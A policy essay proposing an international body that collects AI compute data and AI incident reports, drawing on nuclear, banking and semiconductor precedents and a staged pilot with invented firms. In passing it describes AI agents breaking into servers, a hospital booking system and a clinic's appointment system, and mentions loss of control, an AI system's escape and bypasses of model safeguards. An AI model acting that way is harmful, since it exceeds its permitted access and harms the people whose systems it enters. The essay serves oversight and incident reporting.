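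AI companies have meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption of their own that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow down, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether such cooperation needed special protection.

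Most officials doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading firms from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competition law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The article also cites a 2014 policy statement under which companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns.

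That statement would help with incident reports, because a description of how an agent got past a control is much like the technical information the statement covers. It would help less with compute data, because the number of chips a company runs is close to a measure of its output. It also wouldn't cover an agreement on when to release a model. A data body should therefore keep discussions of the pace of development out of its meetings. Otherwise, a dispute about slowing down could make the statistics part of a court case.

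Before they start, the founders could send the US Justice Department the body's form, a sample table and its publication dates, and ask for an opinion. The department has resumed giving opinions on competition questions that companies submit (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*). A favourable letter would state only the department's own intentions, so states and private parties could still sue. Under American law, anyone injured by an antitrust violation can claim three times the damage.

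Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, whether firms may share data likewise depends on how sensitive, detailed, old and public the data are. The guidelines treat exchanges of future prices or output as especially serious, so the body should not circulate operators' plans for new data centres. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that exchanging information can break EU competition law even without proof of a formal agreement. It also reports that in February 2026 the UK's competition authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a data provider. A company therefore can't assume that sending its figures to a third party instead of to its rivals is safe.

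### Ratings that affect insurance premiums

American nuclear power companies take their industry's confidential rating system seriously. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company privately. Chief executives also learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare, which makes a poor rating embarrassing. A poor rating also costs the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

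INPO has acted against one of its own members. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sharply criticised the owner's management to the company's board, and two top executives soon left. American reactors also became much more dependable. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was also demanding improvements, and owners earned more when their plants ran without stopping.

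The system failed at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years, but neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had discovered it, and the NRC had let the company postpone an inspection by several weeks. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC. Peer reviewers who rely partly on what their hosts show them can miss problems the hosts are ignoring. People who lived near the plant also had no access to INPO's ratings.

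The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, runs similar reviews worldwide. The company that ran Japan's Fukushima plant was a member at the time of the 2011 accident. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

AI developers have less reason to be frank with one another than American nuclear companies had in the 1980s. Those companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help a neighbour without losing customers to it. They also knew that an accident at one plant could close the others. When an AI agent breaks into a server, a competing developer might gain customers. Nuclear operators also need insurance to run a plant, but no general rule requires AI developers to insure against what their agents do. If a law required this, insurers could offer lower premiums to members of the data body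 whose records had passed an outside check.

### Banks that reported on themselves

INPO's members wanted reactors to run safely, but banks that reported to the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) often wanted the published rate to be higher or lower. LIBOR was a set of benchmark interest rates that determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest.

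The averaging stopped one bank from moving the rate far, but a small change could be worth a lot. Suppose that 16 banks submit rates of 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.16 per cent. The middle eight run from 3.05 to 3.12 and average 3.085. If the bank at 3.12 submits 2.90 instead, the administrator discards that figure as too low, but the middle eight now run from 3.04 to 3.11 and average 3.075. On contracts worth $10 billion, that 0.01 percentage point difference is worth $250,000 over three months.

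Some traders asked colleagues to submit rates that would help the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low rates to look healthy, because each bank's rate was public and a high one suggested that others were afraid to lend to it. Barclays settled with American and British authorities in 2012, and banks eventually paid about $9 billion in fines.

AI companies could have both kinds of motive. A developer that is raising money may want to overstate how many chips it has, and one close to a legal threshold may want to leave some out.

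In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together financial regulators, issued 19 principles for benchmarks. The most useful ones for an AI data body say that:

- real transactions should anchor the figure, and the administrator should publish how it ranks other kinds of evidence and when it uses judgement;
- companies that submit data should follow a code of conduct covering who may submit, who checks the figure, and how to deal with conflicts of interest;
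- the administrator should have a complaints procedure, undergo audits, and keep its records for five years.

Invoices, serial numbers and meter readings could take the place of transactions in compute reporting. Each company could name one manager to sign the return, and that manager should not work in sales or investor relations.

The principles could not save LIBOR, because banks did little borrowing of the relevant kind to base their answers on, and after the fines many no longer wanted to give an opinion. In 2017 the British regulator persuaded them to stay on the panel until the end of 2021, and the last dollar panel closed in 2023. LIBOR's main replacement in the United States is based on actual overnight loans. Stricter rules discouraged false reports but also made voluntary reporting riskier for honest banks. A data body that adds penalties without giving members anything in return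 may also lose its best reporters.

### Chip makers and AI developers pool what they know

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) has run a voluntary data exchange among chip makers since the 1980s. They report monthly sales by product type and region, and WSTS combines them into totals. Members can compare their own sales with the market's, and outsiders can subscribe. An industry association publishes the main totals free. Buyers as well as sellers can therefore see the figures, which competition law favours.

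The exchange still depends on its largest members. AMD and Intel reportedly stopped taking part in about 2012. They made nearly all the main processors for personal computers, so once one left, a total for that product would have been mostly the other's sales. Whatever their reasons, the second company had much less to gain from staying. WSTS can use an absent company's published accounts to estimate its sales, but that is harder if the company doesn't report the same products separately. A table of AI chips could have the same problem if Nvidia left. WSTS also counts sales in dollars and units, neither of which shows how much computing power customers bought.

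AI developers already share something more sensitive through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The slides from NIST's May workshop list three kinds of information that members share:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
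- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons.

A small group is a good place to share how attackers got round a developer's safeguards. Rival developers can test their own models the same day, while publishing the method at once would help other attackers. The group also has few enough members that it would be obvious to the rest if one did not report.

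The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, however, and incidents are not one of the three categories. Members might discuss the weakness behind a break-in, but the server's owner is not a member and may not hear about it. The slides also warn against exchanges that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. This caution is reasonable because an engineer might not warn a competitor if doing so started a 15-day deadline, but it would not justify keeping knowledge of serious harm within the group. A data body could accept the forum's technical lessons and still require a separate report whenever an incident affects someone outside the company.

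### Which duties need a law

A rule that only reporters may read works for information the body can keep among its members, such as the details of a new attack. It cannot work for anything that everyone should see, because a silent company would see it too. Those duties need a law behind them, or some other reward:

| Duty | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report chips and power for large sites every quarter | Law | Customers and governments need the totals, so silence would cost a company nothing |
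| Report serious harm and tell the people affected | Law | The company with the worst incident has the most reason not to join |
| Keep records and do not knowingly file false reports | Law | A member that cheats could otherwise resign before an investigation |
| Keep the body's reports out of court | Law | An agreement between members does not bind a judge |
| Share near misses and technical lessons | Membership | Members can receive the details first, while everyone gets urgent warnings |
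| Accept visits from outside experts | Membership, if insurance or contracts depend on it | Nuclear companies accepted them on similar terms |

A legal duty to report compute also removes one common ground for a competition case, because companies that file under it have not agreed with their rivals to exchange anything. The body would still have to publish carefully, since companies could use the figures just as they could if they had agreed to exchange them.

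Near misses are the most debatable entry. GovAI wants governments to require developers to report them. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but could be voluntary for near misses. Her approach is the better starting point, because a reporting duty is hard to enforce when only the developer knows what happened. If the authorities discovered one in 50 hidden near misses, a fine would have to exceed 150 to outweigh the saving of 3 in the example. A law could still require developers to keep records of near misses, so that investigators could find them after something worse had happened.

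Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms. If the leading companies kept a small rival out and then denied it safety information, they could also face a competition case for doing so.

Governments could give companies a reason to join without waiting for new laws by buying AI services only from members that report. In the example where everyone may read, a silent firm is 3 better off than one that reports, so the government's business would have to bring a member more than 3 in profit. With lawsuits and bad publicity included, that profit would have to be more than 9.

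## Should one body collect both kinds of data, and who must join at the start?

A government that buys AI services only from companies that report must decide whether they have to report compute, incidents or both. The two kinds of data need different forms and arrive at different times, but many of the same companies hold both, so a single body could seem the obvious choice.

### What each kind of data adds to the other

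One body would negotiate once with each company over confidentiality and legal protection. Its lawyers, security staff and complaints panel could work on both kinds of data. If the compute staff and the incident staff each cost $7 million a year, and each body spent another $6 million on these common services, one body would cost $20 million a year and two would cost $26 million.

Compute data would also show where to expect incident reports. If a developer tripled its rented capacity and still reported no incidents, the body would have good reason to ask how it had looked for them.

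The two kinds of data are most closely linked in the incident rate, because compute data can be used to check the agent-hours from which the rate is calculated. Suppose an invented developer, Cedar, reports three incidents and 40 million agent-hours in a quarter, or 0.075 incidents per million agent-hours. If it claimed 400 million agent-hours instead, it would look ten times safer, and no one could detect the exaggeration from its incident reports alone. But the compute data would show that Cedar rents 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip can run at most four agents at once, Cedar's agents can't have worked more than about 173 million hours, so the claim of 400 million must be false.

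This is only a rough check, because the number of agents a chip can run depends on the model. Cedar could still claim 160 million agent-hours and look four times safer than it is. Chip-hours can't replace agent-hours as the denominator, because a chip that is training a model may be running no agents at all. The incident staff therefore only need the compute staff to tell them each quarter whether a developer's claimed agent-hours are possible, and they don't need a list of its data centres.

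### How compute data could silence incident reporters

On 16 November 2026 the US government announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. To enforce such a rule, American officials need to know who rents chips in countries like Malaysia, and a thorough compute return would include that information.

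*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such a return could contain. It called for a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large clusters would report the clusters' location and capacity, verify each user's identity and state what the user was doing. The registry would also prepare for a possible organisation that controlled access to compute. The proposal was meant to keep dangerous users from getting enough compute to do serious damage, but an operator with Chinese customers would now see the return as a list of customers it might have to drop.

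Suppose Birch, the invented cloud operator, rents part of a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese company, and an agent running there breaks into a hospital's booking system. Birch finds traces of the break-in when it checks its logs. If the body that wants the incident report also collects tenants' names, Birch's lawyers will worry that questions about the agent will lead to questions about the chips. They may advise Birch to say nothing, and the hospital may never learn what happened.

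Military planners could use compute data too. Satellite images already show where many large data centres are, but a register of what each one does would help an enemy choose which to attack.

Leaving compute data out of the body would not remove all of these fears, because governments can also use information about a model's weaknesses against its developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says the order followed concern about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. After this, a developer may hesitate to report a weakness to any body that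 shares its files with governments.

### Three layouts

| Layout | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One body with shared files | It is cheap, and staff can compare any two figures | One leak exposes everything, and fear about chips spreads to incidents |
| Two bodies | A government can join one and refuse the other | Companies negotiate twice, and nobody may check the agent-hours |
| One secretariat with separate units | The units share lawyers and a complaints panel but not files | Reporters have to trust a barrier inside one organisation |

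The third layout is the best of these if the barrier actually separates the two units. Each unit should have its own staff and storage, and nobody, including the head, should be able to open both sets of files. The units would routinely exchange only a yes or no about each developer's agent-hours. Outside auditors could inspect the access records every year and publish their findings.

The incident form should not include questions about where an agent's chips were or who rented them. When investigators need this information, they could read the records at the operator's premises, as chemical inspectors do with sensitive papers.

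Two bodies would be better if an important government or company would accept incident reporting but refused to join a body that also counted chips. Such a refusal may well happen, since the recent proposals are nearly all about incidents. The charter should therefore allow the compute and incident units to separate later.

### What people have proposed

| Proposal | Who would report | Who would read | Who has signed |
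|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory, 2023 | Not specified | Governments and the public | Nobody; researchers proposed it |
| Global Compute Registry, 2024 | Owners of large clusters in member states | The organisation that runs it; the public gets a yearly report | Nobody; researchers proposed it |
| Call for control of frontier models, 21 September 2026 | Governments and regional organisations would share incident reports | Not specified | 31 countries and the EU by late October |
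| Scientists' letter, 13 October 2026 | Presumably organisations that build or test models with hacking skills | The new body, and eventually the public | About 400 scientists from 34 countries |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October 2026 | Governments, businesses and other users | Participating countries | Nobody yet |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Companies and governments | Not specified for incidents; the public for test results | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups |
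| UN meetings, 15 December 2026 and May 2027 | Nobody; these are discussions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The proposed Global AI Observatory comes closest to a joint body. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) wanted it to run a standard incident database, keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and collect figures on where AI is and what people spend on it. Like the UN's climate panel, it would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments, although it could offer them model laws. The proposal is weaker on why companies would hand over their data. It relies on persuading them that they cannot control the agenda for long without pooling knowledge, and few company lawyers would accept that as a reason.

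The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) urges governments to improve transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels. Twenty-two leaders signed first, including those of Kenya, Singapore and Germany. Eleven more countries, including France, had joined by 28 October, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The call is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

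Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies would carry on as before in the meantime. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that governments should instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking. This is a good reason not to wait for a new institution, but a weak argument against collecting reports now, because prosecutors can only act on incidents that somebody has discovered.

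The scientists' letter, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also calls for a single body that would both set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A developer that reported an AI system's escape would then be admitting to the standard-setter that it might have broken the standard. The letter says voluntary commitments are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

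Singapore's proposal is much more modest. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users see failures and near misses too. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he suggested agreeing on incident categories first, then finding secure ways to exchange reports, and only then considering a wider framework. The pilot would be voluntary and would respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

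Wong's proposed voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders would fill a large gap in the existing schemes, most of which rely on developers. It could also produce the separate outside list that a body needs to estimate how many incidents developers have missed. But the pilot might not happen. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong proposed it, announced expert talks without a timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

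Companies as well as countries signed the Paris Call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- the civil society groups LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

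Global News also names Japan, but Japan is not on the list. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Japanese and British prime ministers took part in the meeting that produced the call, and Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its 2027 G20 presidency.

The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of a system. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they will also study a special mechanism for international cooperation, and that governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The call's public repository is for the results of model tests, not incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the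 text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He may be right about companies that want to hide something, but a data body could still use the promise to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they intend to keep it.

The UN meetings could give a body wider support. Biometric Update describes the General Assembly's informal December session as preparation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. Its foreign minister pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification, treating these as separate jobs. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

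No published account of the 2026 proposals mentions regular reports of chips or electricity. The closest official support for collecting compute data came from a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the IEA. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that China was one of the first 61 countries to sign, while the United States and Britain did not. Electricity would therefore be a sensible subject for early talks with China, although it is only a rough guide to compute.

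### What the United States and China accept

On 26 September 2026 the American and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing needed to find out quickly whether it was under attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking how the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end.

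When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments had made little progress in two months. They had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope and operation were still unclear. Even a working channel would not replace a data body, because only two governments would read the reports and neither has promised to publish anything.

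Trump opposes international regulation of AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control it (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). At Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

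A body that only collected and published data would make no rules, so Trump could accept it without changing his position. His own task force is considering compulsory incident reports within the United States. He would have more reason to object if the founders presented the body as a first step towards the institution in the September call. They should keep the data body legally separate from any organisation that sets standards or checks whether countries obey them.

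China is friendlier to international rules. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and at Shenzhen he urged the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks. But China has signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. It has also been secretive about its oil and grain stocks, so it may not supply figures on AI even though it supports common rules.

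### Can a body start without them?

The body can start collecting incident data with only some firms, even if their government has not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government did not, and in the earlier example three firms were enough to make sharing worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the important firms missing from SAFE, so SAFE's members and the Paris Call's signatories would together cover far more of the industry than either group alone.

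Coverage would still have gaps. BetaKit notes that Google and Meta have not signed the Paris Call, and their AI systems have also entered other organisations' computers. None of the ten companies that signed is Chinese. The body could record what outsiders report about absent developers, but it could not calculate those developers' incident rates without their agent-hours.

Compute data is harder to collect because the United States and China dominate AI supercomputing, so a body that depended on other governments for its figures would miss most of it. The body could instead ask the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Only Microsoft among them has signed the Paris Call, and if it reported alone, the total would be Microsoft's own figure.

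Chinese cloud operators are unlikely to join without their government's approval, so the body could publish outside estimates for China and give world totals with and without it, as AMIS does for grain. The American government could also forbid its companies to report, and the June order to Anthropic shows that it can act suddenly. Before starting, the founders should ask it for a written statement that it does not object.

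The body therefore needs these members at the start:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and at least one other frontier developer;
- about ten countries from several regions, including some with no frontier developer;
- before compute reporting begins, at least three of the five largest owners.

The American and Chinese governments should have an open invitation to join either unit, but neither should be able to delay the start by not replying.

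### A staged start

JODI began with a trial, and this body could do the same, starting with incidents because they already have political support. The thresholds below are suggestions:

| Stage | What happens | Test before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident pilot, February to July 2027 | Developers and users report in the same categories; the body publishes lessons without names | Two staff members working separately choose the same category for 80 per cent of reports, and at least three developers have reported or confirmed that they found nothing |
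| 2. Compute trial, two quarters from July 2027 | Owners report chips and metered power; the body publishes only who replied | Three of the five largest owners reply, and for 80 per cent of sites an outside estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the meter |
| 3. Public compute totals, 2028 | Regional totals appear on fixed dates | For a year, nobody leaks a return or uses one to punish a reporter, and the body publishes at least one figure that a large reporter disputes |
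| 4. Incident rates, from 2029 | The compute unit checks agent-hours, and the body publishes each developer's rate | Outside auditors can reproduce the rates, and developers with poor rates keep reporting |

The February start would give the founders about three months of reports to show at the UN's meeting in May. The incident unit should continue even if the compute trial fails its test.

Suppose that during the pilot, on 1 March 2027, an agent that Cedar is testing enters the appointment system of a clinic in Nairobi. The clinic notices an unfamiliar account on 4 March and reports it through a Kenyan ministry. The incident unit asks every developer in the pilot to search its records, and Cedar confirms on 9 March that the agent was its own. The clinic learns the same day which files the agent opened. Other developers learn that a test had a live internet connection by mistake, but not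 whose test it was.

One staff member files the case under "unauthorised access" and another under "loss of control". Both labels are reasonable, so the unit counts this as a disagreement and changes the form to allow two labels. It publishes the lesson by 7 June, 90 days after Cedar's confirmation.

Alder, the invented cloud operator, sends its first compute return for the quarter from July to September. It started with 60,000 chips, received 14,000 and retired 3,000, so it declares 71,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 99 megawatts, and the site's meter shows 97. An outside analyst who has not seen the return estimates 80 megawatts. The meter reading is 1.2 times that estimate, so the site passes. During the trial, the public learns only that Alder replied.

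In the third stage, the same return would go into a regional total. Suppose Birch has 40,000 chips in the region and small firms have 12,000. The small firms' chips are less than 20 per cent of Alder's 71,000, so Birch could estimate Alder's figure too closely from the total. The body therefore adds a neighbouring region, where small firms have another 30,000 chips, and publishes a combined total of 153,000.

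Alder also reports in its return that it rents out 26,000 chips, but the form has no field for the tenants' names. Users will dislike this, because a table of chips by location can't show who is using them. At the start, though, a complete count of chips is more useful than a list of tenants that operators would be afraid to complete. The body should print a warning under the table that it does not show who is using the chips.

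Cedar rents 20,000 of those chips and has agreed to let the compute unit confirm this with Alder. In the fourth stage, the incident unit asks the compute unit whether Cedar's claim of 40 million agent-hours is possible, and the compute unit says it is. If Cedar had claimed 400 million, the compute unit would have said no, and the incident unit would have withheld Cedar's rate and published the reason.
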